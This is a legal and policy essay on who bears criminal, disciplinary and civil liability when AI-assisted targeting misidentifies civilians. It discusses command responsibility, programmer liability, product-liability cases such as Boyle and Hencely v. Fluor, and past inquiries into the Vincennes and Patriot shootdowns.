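Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty because of what subordinates did. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the doctrine from Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to Article 28 of the Rome Statute. Under Article 28(a), a military commander is liable only if forces under their effective control committed crimes because the commander failed to control them properly, and the commander knew or should have known of the crimes but did not take proper measures against them.

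**Effective control** means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. In 2016 the ICC's trial judges listed signs of it in their judgment on Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had killed, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. The signs include the power to give orders, to ensure that troops obey them, and to discipline or remove people. A commander normally has this control over the unit's analysts. Whether it extends to vendor staff in the operations room depends on whether the commander can in practice direct them or send them home, whatever their contract says.

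**Knowledge** is easier to prove against a military commander than against a civilian superior. A commander who was unaware of current or imminent crimes can still be liable if, in the circumstances, they "should have known". Under Article 28(b), a civilian superior is liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Just Security's analysis of Minab mistakenly applies the civilian test to military commanders. Under the correct test, a general who never read the reports of misidentified trucks may be liable for failing to read them. A defence minister or a vendor's manager in the same position could argue that they did not consciously disregard any information because none had reached them.

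The error may not change Just Security's conclusion about Minab. The question is whether the commander should have known that subordinates were committing crimes, and an outdated database entry does not by itself indicate a crime.

**Necessary and reasonable measures** were the deciding issue in the Bemba case. The trial judges convicted Bemba, but in June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, with the dissenters voting to uphold the conviction. The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. It held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not compare what he did with everything that seems possible in hindsight. After this ruling, a prosecutor in a software case would be wise to name specific steps that the commander could have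 taken at the time.

Spadaro suggests what such steps might be. Commanders should make sure operators understand how the system works, how it can malfunction and how to switch it off. They can limit the area and time in which a unit uses it, choose a lower level of automation, and demand reports on each attack. After an error, they may have to stop using the system until it is fixed. On the well-drillers' road, a commander could have raised the threshold or sent fewer flags to each analyst without any new equipment.

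Failing to take such steps can be wrong even when it is not criminal. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of Commanders* notes that commanders can violate their duties under the law of war without committing a war crime as the ICC defines it. Article 86 of the Protocol, for example, refers to a subordinate's "breach", a wider term than "crime", and provides for disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility.

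### Machines as subordinates, and honest operators

An autonomous weapon may attack without any human subordinate deciding to. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, propose treating the weapon as the subordinate. According to Spadaro, they argue that commanders can direct the weapon, restrict it to an area or period, and withdraw or replace it, much as they can with soldiers.

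Spadaro replies that commanders do these things with every weapon. But they cannot train a machine to have common sense or basic morality, deter it with punishment, or hand it over to a prosecutor. If effective control means being able to punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, nobody has effective control over a weapon. She also doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves any purpose of punishment. That goes slightly too far, since deactivation does stop the weapon from causing more harm, but her main argument does not depend on it.

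A commander who uses a decision-support system still has human subordinates, but they may have committed no crime. In Spadaro's view, a commander is liable only for a subordinate's crime that is complete in all its elements, including the mental element. On that view, if the analyst honestly believed the target was a launcher, there is no crime for which the commander can be liable.

A commander who gives analysts forty seconds per image and never tells them how often the software is wrong makes their mistakes more likely to be honest ones, and is therefore less likely to be convicted under Article 28. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that accountability gaps come from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and are not inherent in AI, which fits this commander's case well.

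Buchan and Tsagourias would close the gap by requiring only that the forbidden act occurred. They start from an accepted distinction between justifications and excuses. If a subordinate kills in lawful self-defence, the killing is justified and the superior is not liable either. If the subordinate is excused because of mental illness, the killing is still unlawful, and the superior may be liable for not preventing it. They infer that a superior can be liable even when no one else is culpable.

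Spadaro objects that excuses apply in exceptional circumstances, but a machine's inability to form intent is permanent. The analogy also fits poorly for an honest analyst, who needs no excuse because an element of the crime was missing.

Other scholars would change the law by amending the Rome Statute, agreeing on a new treaty, or revising military manuals and penal codes until customary law follows. Spadaro considers such changes neither necessary nor useful. She argues that they would make anyone nominally in control liable for negligence, contrary to the principle of no punishment without fault. She quotes Rebecca Crootof, who considers it unjust to punish commanders for what an autonomous weapon does when they can "neither predict nor punish" it.

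That is a good objection to liability for surprising failures, but it is much weaker when the commander has a test report showing that most flags are wrong. A narrower offence, such as knowingly using targeting software that has not undergone a required test, would avoid most of the objection because it would punish commanders for their own failing and would not require a subordinate to have committed a crime.

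Under Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone else, even if the second person is not criminally responsible. A commander who knows that the truck carries a drilling rig and lets a deceived crew destroy it can be guilty as a perpetrator. The prosecutor still has to prove the commander's intent, so this provision is of little help against someone who merely suspected that the label was wrong.

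Spadaro points out that a first malfunction may not be anyone's war crime, but it puts both commander and operator on notice. If the unit keeps striking trucks with the same false label, a claim of ignorance becomes harder to believe. For command responsibility, though, the operators must also know about the first error. If the commander hides it from them, their next strike will still be an honest mistake, and the prosecutor will have to charge the commander directly instead of relying on command responsibility.

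### Programmers

The ICC cannot try the vendor as a company, because Article 25 limits the Court's jurisdiction to natural persons. National laws differ. Spadaro notes that American courts can convict a corporation of crimes its agents commit on its behalf and for its benefit, while German criminal law does not hold companies responsible.

The engineers are natural persons, and Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) considers when a court might convict one. The case is easy if an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians, but a harder and more likely case is one where the software kills civilians although nobody designed it to.

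A prosecutor must first connect the programming to the attack. If the software had included a class for drilling rigs, it might not have labelled the truck a launcher, but different choices by many other people might also have prevented the mistake. Bo therefore prefers theories of causation based on whether the programmer could foresee the risk and whether preventing it was part of their job. A badly designed algorithm may meet that test. If someone else labelled the training images wrongly, or the enemy changed its tactics after the software was finished, the programmer is probably not responsible. If the enemy interfered with the system's data, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether they could have foreseen the interference and protected against it.

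Timing is another difficulty. Under the Rome Statute, a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. An engineer may have picked the training images in peacetime, perhaps years before the war. Bo argues that a programmer's control can continue after the programming is done, because the earlier decisions still affect how the weapon behaves. The link to the conflict is much easier to prove if the engineer updates the software during the war. An engineer who lowers the threshold halfway through a campaign, after seeing the list of wrong strikes, has acted during the conflict and knowing the risk.

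Criminal liability also depends on the mental element. Carelessness is enough for some homicide offences in national law, such as those covering fatal car crashes, but Bo holds that negligence cannot make a programmer guilty of a war crime. Whether recklessness is enough under the Rome Statute is disputed for both programmers and commanders. If it is not, she warns, programmers will escape responsibility in most of the cases people expect.

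Charging the engineer as an accomplice would not make this much easier. Article 25(3)(c) covers people who assist a crime, including by providing the means, but only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A vendor's manager who leaves bad test results out of the manual to protect a sale has behaved very badly, but does not meet that requirement, because their purpose is to make money.

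Bo does not want prosecutors to charge engineers for every error. According to the Asser Institute's *In or out of control?*, she worries that too much criminal law could hold back technology that might reduce casualties. Other remedies, such as product liability and state responsibility, may often be more suitable.

### Dereliction of duty and the Kunduz air strike

Many mistaken strikes will never come before the ICC. It can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or if the accused is a national of one. The United States and Iran are not members, so the Court could deal with the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. Otherwise, any prosecution would be left to national courts, including military ones.

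Military law can punish carelessness without a war crimes charge. Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence. The prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge for an error like the one reported at Minab, because the prosecutor need not prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

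An analyst who skipped a required second check on the truck could be charged with negligent dereliction of duty, as could a commander who ignored a rule requiring someone to test the software from overhead. The penalty is much lighter than for a war crime because the prosecutor has to prove a neglected duty, not an intention to kill civilians. The US Manual for Courts-Martial sets a maximum of eighteen months' confinement for negligent dereliction that results in death.

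The charge also requires that someone had a duty to perform the check. If no order required anybody to check the age of a database entry, each person can answer that it was not their job. Armed forces therefore partly decide in advance whether such a prosecution is possible, by assigning each check to a specific post or leaving it to everyone. The Code generally does not cover engineers at the vendor's offices, but it can cover contractors who accompany forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation.

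In Germany's best-known case of this kind, the commander faced a similar problem of identification, though no AI was involved. On the night of 3–4 September 2009, insurgents near Kunduz in Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in a river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the nearby German base, feared that the insurgents would use the tankers as bombs against it. The aircraft's infrared video showed people only as dots. An Afghan informant said that they were all insurgents, and Klein had his staff check this with him at least seven times. The American aircrew offered to fly low over the sandbank first to scatter the people, but Klein refused and ordered the strike.

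Estimates of the death toll ranged from several dozen to more than 140. Many of the dead were civilians, some of whom had come to collect fuel. Calling one informant seven times was a weak check, much like running one model seven times on the same image.

The German federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in April 2010. The relevant offence under Germany's code of international crimes required Klein to have expected with certainty that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor concluded that he had believed only insurgents were present. The prosecutor also ruled out murder under the ordinary criminal code, considering the strike lawful under the law of war given what Klein knew at the time. The armed forces closed their disciplinary inquiry without charging him and later promoted him to general.

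Germany paid $5,000 each to about a hundred victims or their families without accepting legal liability. When relatives sued for more, the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims in 2016. It held that German state liability law did not cover combat operations abroad, and that Klein had not culpably breached his duties in any case.

Abdul Hanan, who lost two young sons in the strike, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court unanimously found that Germany had met its duty to investigate the deaths effectively. It did not decide whether the strike itself was lawful. The judges accepted that reliable evidence, including radio recordings and aircraft video from that night, had allowed the prosecutor to establish what Klein believed. An equally thorough investigation of a strike based on an AI label would also need the scores on the analyst's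 screen, the software version and the test results the commander had received.

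## When must the maker pay?

The engineers behind the targeting software are unlikely to face a war crimes charge over the well-drillers, but the company that employs them may owe the families money. Product liability law requires a maker to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. The families would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect helped cause the strike, but not that anyone meant to kill civilians. In the United States they would also have to get past federal rules that have stopped most suits over weapons.

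### When is a wrong label a defect?

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, defines them in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger, and a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have done so. For both design and warning defects, the omission must also make the product unreasonably unsafe.

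The maker must pay for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. Few perception errors are manufacturing defects, though, because copies of a program are normally identical. A camera fitted at the wrong angle in the factory or a model file corrupted on one drone would qualify. If every copy of the software labels a folded drilling rig as a launcher, the families have to argue that the design was defective.

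The families cannot prove their case with the wrong label alone. Software with a 5% false alarm rate can flag 49 harmless vehicles in a week and still be working as designed. Most American courts would use a risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In many states the families would also have to describe a reasonable alternative design. Courts in some states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, but ordinary consumers don't know how often to expect a drone to mistake a drilling rig for a launcher.

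A higher threshold would be a weak alternative design. It reduces false alarms but lets more launchers go undetected, so the vendor could argue that it only moves the danger from one group of people to another. Better training images would be a stronger alternative because they can reduce both kinds of error.

The judge Learned Hand put this kind of comparison into a formula in 1947, in a negligence case about a barge that had broken loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

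B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Courts weigh much the same things when they judge a design.

Suppose the vendor could spend $4 million on overhead images of drilling rigs, cranes and other civilian machinery, retrain the software and halve its false alarms. An army will use the software for two years on ten roads like the one in the example, which means about 51,000 false alarms without the fix. If analysts, officers and legal advisers together stop all but one in 5,000, the army will hit about ten harmless vehicles. With two people in each, twenty will die, and the fix would save ten of them. At an assumed $10 million per life, the $4 million fix would prevent $100 million of harm, so a court could well call its omission a design defect.

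The result depends heavily on how well people check the labels. If they stop all but one false alarm in a million, the fix prevents only about $500,000 of harm, which is less than it costs. It breaks even when roughly one false alarm in 127,000 gets through. A vendor will therefore want to persuade the court that analysts check very carefully. But makers have to design for foreseeable mistakes by users, and any vendor can foresee that people with forty seconds per image will accept some wrong labels.

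The fix might also make the software miss more launchers. The software would encounter about 20,800 launchers on those roads in two years, so a drop of one percentage point in its detection rate would mean about 208 more misses. If one in twenty of those missed launchers went on to kill somebody, the retrained software would lead to about as many deaths as it prevented. The vendor's expert witnesses would probably focus on this risk.

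Failure to warn is often easier to prove, because a warning costs almost nothing. The vendor could have written in the manual that it had tested the software only on images taken at an angle. It would owe that warning to the army, since the drillers could not have acted on it. A vendor need not warn an expert buyer about dangers the buyer already knows, but it usually must disclose those that only its own tests reveal. The families would still have to show that the army would have acted differently if it had known, which is hard if the army never reads manuals. A warning also doesn't excuse every bad design, and it may not be enough if the vendor could have fixed the overhead problem cheaply.

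### The new European rules

American courts disagree about whether software sold on its own is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question for its member states by listing software among products. It covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*), and its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. The new rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use in the Union after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive.

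Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after the sale. Claimants do not have to describe an alternative design, but a better product on the market does not by itself prove a defect.

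Claimants also get help with evidence. Once they show that their claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the vendor in the drillers' case refused to hand over its test results, the court would presume that the software was defective. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult for the families to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court would presume what they could not prove, provided they had shown that it was likely. The vendor could try to rebut any of these presumptions.

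Article 13 may matter even more for decision-support systems. A maker's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage, so the vendor would not owe the families less because an analyst confirmed the label. The vendor could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but one test flight directly over a road would have revealed this one. A vendor that still controls the software through updates also remains liable if it fails to supply an update that safety requires.

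The directive does not exclude military products. It does exclude nuclear accidents covered by international conventions, and free software developed outside commercial activity. It probably covers a European company that sells targeting software to a European army. It probably does not cover an army that writes its own software, because the definitions require commercial activity, or an American company that supplies the US Army outside the Union. For a strike abroad, a European court would first have to decide which country's law applied, and might choose the law of the place where the men died. The ministry that bought the software could ask the court to protect its confidential information.

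The directive gives no defence to makers who followed a government's design. It does excuse a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, but a specification in a purchase contract is hardly a legal requirement. A company that makes only a component has a better defence if the error came from the main manufacturer's instructions.

The EU's AI Act is of little use to the drillers' families because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the liability directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect. Because the AI Act's rules don't apply to a vendor of purely military software, the families would have to show that the vendor broke another safety rule or rely on one of the other presumptions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over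 someone's fault in developing or using AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against careless users therefore still depend mostly on national law.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and Congress is still debating federal rules for AI. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defects. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley was still pressing for liability rules a year later, at odds with much of his party and the White House. Hawley then introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy, described in Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026), but it covers hacking by AI agents and would not help the drillers' families.

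Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care for AI companies, but their draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, such a law could remove some claims and create others.

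### Why American weapon makers have rarely paid

The US government cannot be sued unless it consents. It consented to many negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but kept its immunity for claims arising from combatant activities in time of war. The same act protects "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve official judgement, such as choosing a design for a helicopter. Neither exception mentions private companies, but judges extended the protection to them through preemption, the doctrine by which federal law displaces a claim under state law.

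The U.S. Supreme Court took the main step in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, since water pressure held it shut, and a jury awarded him $725,000. By five votes to four, the justices held that state law cannot make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

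1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia explained that without the third condition, a company could protect its contract by keeping quiet about a danger and still be safe from lawsuits.

The defence can apply even if the government did not draw up the design. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" by an official who never noticed the defect. He added that the defence would apply even against children injured if the helicopter had crashed on a beach.

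Four years later, in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided a case about misidentification. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Relatives of the victims sued the government for negligence and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system for design defects. The court was willing to hear the case because awarding damages would not require it to direct military operations, but it ruled against the relatives on both claims.

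The government was immune even though nobody had declared war. On the claims against the companies, the judges held that in wartime neither the United States nor its contractors owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force. They gave three reasons for keeping tort law out of combat. First, Congress did not want troops to hesitate. Second, war has countless innocent victims on all sides, and it would make little sense to compensate only a few of them. Third, few Americans would want to punish service members who acted to save their own lives.

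These reasons apply much better to a sailor with minutes to decide than to an engineer with years to test a display. Fear of lawsuits could make the sailor too slow to fire, but it would probably make the engineer test more. Only the argument about innocent victims applies equally to both.

In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California extended the protection to manufacturing defects and to American victims. A Maverick missile from a US aircraft had killed six Marines in the 1991 Gulf War, and their families said a flaw in that particular missile had sent it off course. The judge found that liability would make manufacturers too cautious when troops need weapons quickly, but conceded in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, all the equipment used in that war had been made in peacetime.

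The judge also relied on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. To prove that a flaw caused the deaths, the families would have had to rule out pilot error and enemy jamming, and the evidence on both was secret.

The privilege also ended the American case that most resembles the drillers'. In April 2003 a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, over Iraq. His widow alleged in *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008) that the Patriot system often mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and that its maker knew this. Raytheon replied that the Army had known of the system's limits and accepted them when it went to war, but said it could not prove this without secret documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts accepted that she could make out an initial case from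 public information, but dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets. The widow lost a case she might have won, and nobody tested Raytheon's account in public.

### *Hencely v. Fluor*

Judges disagreed for years about how far combat protects contractors from liability. On 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of that protection by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*.

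The case concerned Fluor's supervision of an employee, not a product. Fluor ran logistics at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan, and the Army required it to hire Afghans where possible. One of them, Ahmad Nayeb, had past links to the Taliban that the military knew about when it approved him. In November 2016 he built a bomb on the base and walked towards a crowd at a Veterans Day race. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, stopped him to ask questions, and Nayeb detonated his vest. The explosion killed five people and left Hencely permanently disabled. Army investigators put most of the blame on Fluor, which had let Nayeb take tools he did not need for his job and failed to escort him off the base after his shift.

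Hencely sued for negligence under South Carolina law. The federal appeals court that covers the state threw the case out, holding that federal law preempts any such claim if the contractor was part of combatant activities under military command, even if it had disobeyed the military's instructions.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, found no basis for that rule in the Constitution, in any statute or in *Boyle*. A contractor has a defence when it did what the government told it to do. Even if the government's interest in combat can displace state law, it does so only where the challenged conduct "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Thomas also cited an 1804 case in which the Court made a naval captain pay for wrongly seizing a Danish ship on orders from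 Washington.

For software vendors, the most important passage may be Thomas's aside about *Boyle* that there would generally be no preemption if the equipment was a stock model, or if the government's specifications did not address the alleged defect. The decision did not depend on this point, so lower courts could give it less weight, but *Boyle* itself had used similar examples: stock helicopters that an official orders by model number, and an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity.

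Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissented, arguing that the Constitution leaves war entirely to the federal government, so state tort law cannot apply to it. He expected Fluor to blame the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base, which would require a jury to judge military policy and might require commanders to testify. This objection is serious when contractor and commander both contributed to the harm, as they usually will in a targeting case. But it supports limiting evidence or asking Congress to legislate, and it seems too broad a reason to excuse a company that broke its instructions.

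Lawyers for contractors disagree about how much has changed. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), Robert Wagman says the decision "does not change anything", while David Panzer sees a new risk and says companies will build it into their prices. Congress could still restore the wider protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress has already passed a similar statute for atomic weapons testing.

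### The same software, sold three ways

Suppose first that the US Army wrote or approved detailed specifications for the software that mislabelled the drillers' truck. The specifications list twenty classes, none of them for drilling rigs, and fix the threshold. If the vendor followed them and told the Army about every danger it knew of, *Boyle* protects it against a claim about the missing class. This defence still works in ordinary cases. Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit* describes a 2019 ruling that barred claims against the makers of an Osprey aircraft that crashed after its engine took in sand.

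But machine learning makes the defence harder to use. An official can inspect a drawing of a hatch, but nobody can read a neural network's weights and see that it will confuse drilling rigs with launchers. A contract may require 95% detection and a 5% false alarm rate but leave the choice of training images to the vendor. Such a contract resembles the air conditioner more than the hatch, because the Army specified a result and the vendor chose how to reach it. The vendor could answer that the Army tested the finished system and accepted its errors. A court should ask whether those tests included views from overhead. If they did, the Army knowingly accepted the weakness. If not, it is hard to say that any official approved it.

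If the Army bought the software off the shelf, by version number, the vendor has a much weaker defence. The Army may have had no view on how the standard package handles drilling rigs, in which case a suit over that feature would not challenge a military decision. The vendor would still have a defence for anything the Army changed. If a unit lowered the threshold or retrained the model on its own images, and that caused the wrong label, the families' suit would challenge the military's own conduct.

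The vendor has least protection if it knew that the software failed from overhead and left the results out of the manual. It then fails *Boyle*'s third condition, even if it otherwise followed precise specifications. It keeps the defence if it proves that the Army already knew, because the condition covers only dangers unknown to the government. But the proof would probably be in classified test reports. As in the Patriot case, a court might accept that the families have a good claim but still dismiss it because the vendor's defence depends on secret evidence.

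### What still blocks foreign victims

The drillers' families could not sue the US government for negligence, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. The families would have to sue the vendor, which would rely on *Koohi*.

The Supreme Court did not mention *Koohi* in its Fluor decision, so *Koohi* has not been formally overruled. A vendor can also fairly distinguish the cases, because an enemy injured Hencely, whereas the US Navy itself chose to fire on Flight 655. The families would reply that they are challenging the software's design, as the passengers' relatives did, and that the Ninth Circuit never asked who had chosen the design. It ruled out any duty of care in combat, which is close to the blanket approach the Supreme Court has now rejected. The families have the better argument about stock software and hidden defects, but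 *Koohi* may survive where the military chose the feature that caused the error.

Even if *Koohi* no longer protects the vendor, the vendor can argue that the analyst and the officer broke the chain of causation. Raytheon made this argument about Lieutenant White's death, listing seven failings or choices by the military and the pilot, including the crew's failure to examine the radar data more closely before firing. The argument is weaker for a decision-support system, because the vendor sells the software so that people will act on its labels, and an officer who trusts a label is using the product as intended.

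The families may also have to sue under foreign law. Many American courts apply the law of the place where the injury happened, and Alito warned that Hencely's case might go to trial under Afghan law as it stood in 2016. The majority answered that American judges have long applied foreign law. The result for the drillers could depend on whether their country has strict product liability or requires proof of carelessness.

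The state secrets privilege remains the hardest obstacle, because *Hencely* did not change it. Even so, three Iraqis who had been detained at Abu Ghraib prison won a case in which the government used the privilege. In 2024 a jury awarded them $42 million in their suit against the contractor CACI over torture. According to Bloomberg Law, CACI argued unsuccessfully on appeal that the privilege had kept it from getting a fair trial. But those men could testify about what had happened to them, whereas the drillers' families would not know which company's software had labelled the truck unless the military told them.

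If victims did win, the vendor might have to pay for the Army's mistakes as well as its own. Alito pointed out that some states let a victim recover the whole sum from any one of the parties at fault, and the Army would be immune. Vendors would then charge more for targeting software, so the government would indirectly pay for some of the harm its immunity covers.

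## Whom did earlier military inquiries blame?

Probably only a military inquiry would see all the evidence behind the well-drillers' deaths: the software's scores, the orders and the test reports. Critics complain that such inquiries fault the people at the console and spare both the designers of the equipment and the commanders who set the conditions for its use. As early as 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, from leaked findings on the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, that blame had fallen on the sailors and not on the ship's Aegis system. Official findings from that case and six later ones support the complaint about designers better than the one about commanders.

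### The *Vincennes* and a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments. He had unusually good evidence because the ship's tapes had recorded the aircraft's path second by second, as well as the buttons that operators pressed and the data on their consoles.

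According to the tapes, the airliner climbed and sent a civilian identification code from take-off until two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The warship's captain, Will Rogers, believed he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards his ship.

The F-14 label came from a badly designed control. Warships identify aircraft by sending a radio query, which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. This method is called identification friend or foe (IFF). A sailor selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that read the codes did not follow the selected aircraft. For almost ninety seconds it kept receiving signals from the area around the airfield. Fogarty thought it had probably picked up a military aircraft parked there, because the weather that day carried signals unusually far. The sailor announced an F-14. Aegis never attached the military code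 to the airliner, but a crew member typed "F-14" beside its symbol on the large screens in front of the captain. Those screens could not display a live altitude.

Shortly before Rogers fired, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. He may have misread the shrinking distance as altitude. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress distorts new data to fit a story they already believe. Three other crew members supported him, though it is unclear whether they reached that view independently.

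It was possible to recognise the aircraft as an airliner. One officer did notice that it was climbing. He jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two sailors took it for a flight carrying pilgrims, and their captain judged it no threat to his own ship and turned his attention elsewhere.

Rogers had little time, however. Seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and his decision. He knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds of that time, and he was also directing the gun battle. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about half that distance away. He then turned the firing key himself, which made him the operator as well as the commander.

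Fogarty concluded that no one in the Navy had been negligent or culpable, and recommended no disciplinary action. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, disagreed about the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names him as Commander Lustig. Crist pointed out that a quick look at Lustig's console would have shown the aircraft climbing, and issued him a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling the letter, partly because such letters are meant to be private and the publicity had made that impossible. The Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. No one else was sanctioned, and the Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his time in command.

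Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a battle. He also called the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings significantly negligent, which is hard to reconcile with Fogarty's findings. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the distress frequency, and that the American warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

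The reviewers disagreed about the altitude error too. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. But Fogarty had listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, so Crowe's argument looks too convenient. Rogers might well have fired anyway, but a correct altitude report would have given him one less reason to, and made the officer who suspected a commercial flight look more credible.

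Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Crowe added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Yet Fogarty also asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the code reader follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted more "human engineering" of the displays. These recommendations amount to criticism of the design, though neither admiral called them that. A court dismissed the relatives' lawsuit, so the makers paid nothing, and the Navy kept buying Aegis ships.

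Without the tapes, the crew's version might have survived. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists Crowe's first claims to the press, all of them wrong: the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the United States told Iran within weeks that it would offer compensation, but the families waited years. In 1996 the two governments settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims without admitting liability.

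### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both airmen. Patriot's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

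The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board began with the rules Patriot's computer used to recognise hostile missiles, which relied on flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

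The board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to fire early and trust the system but gave little attention to spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct links to its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

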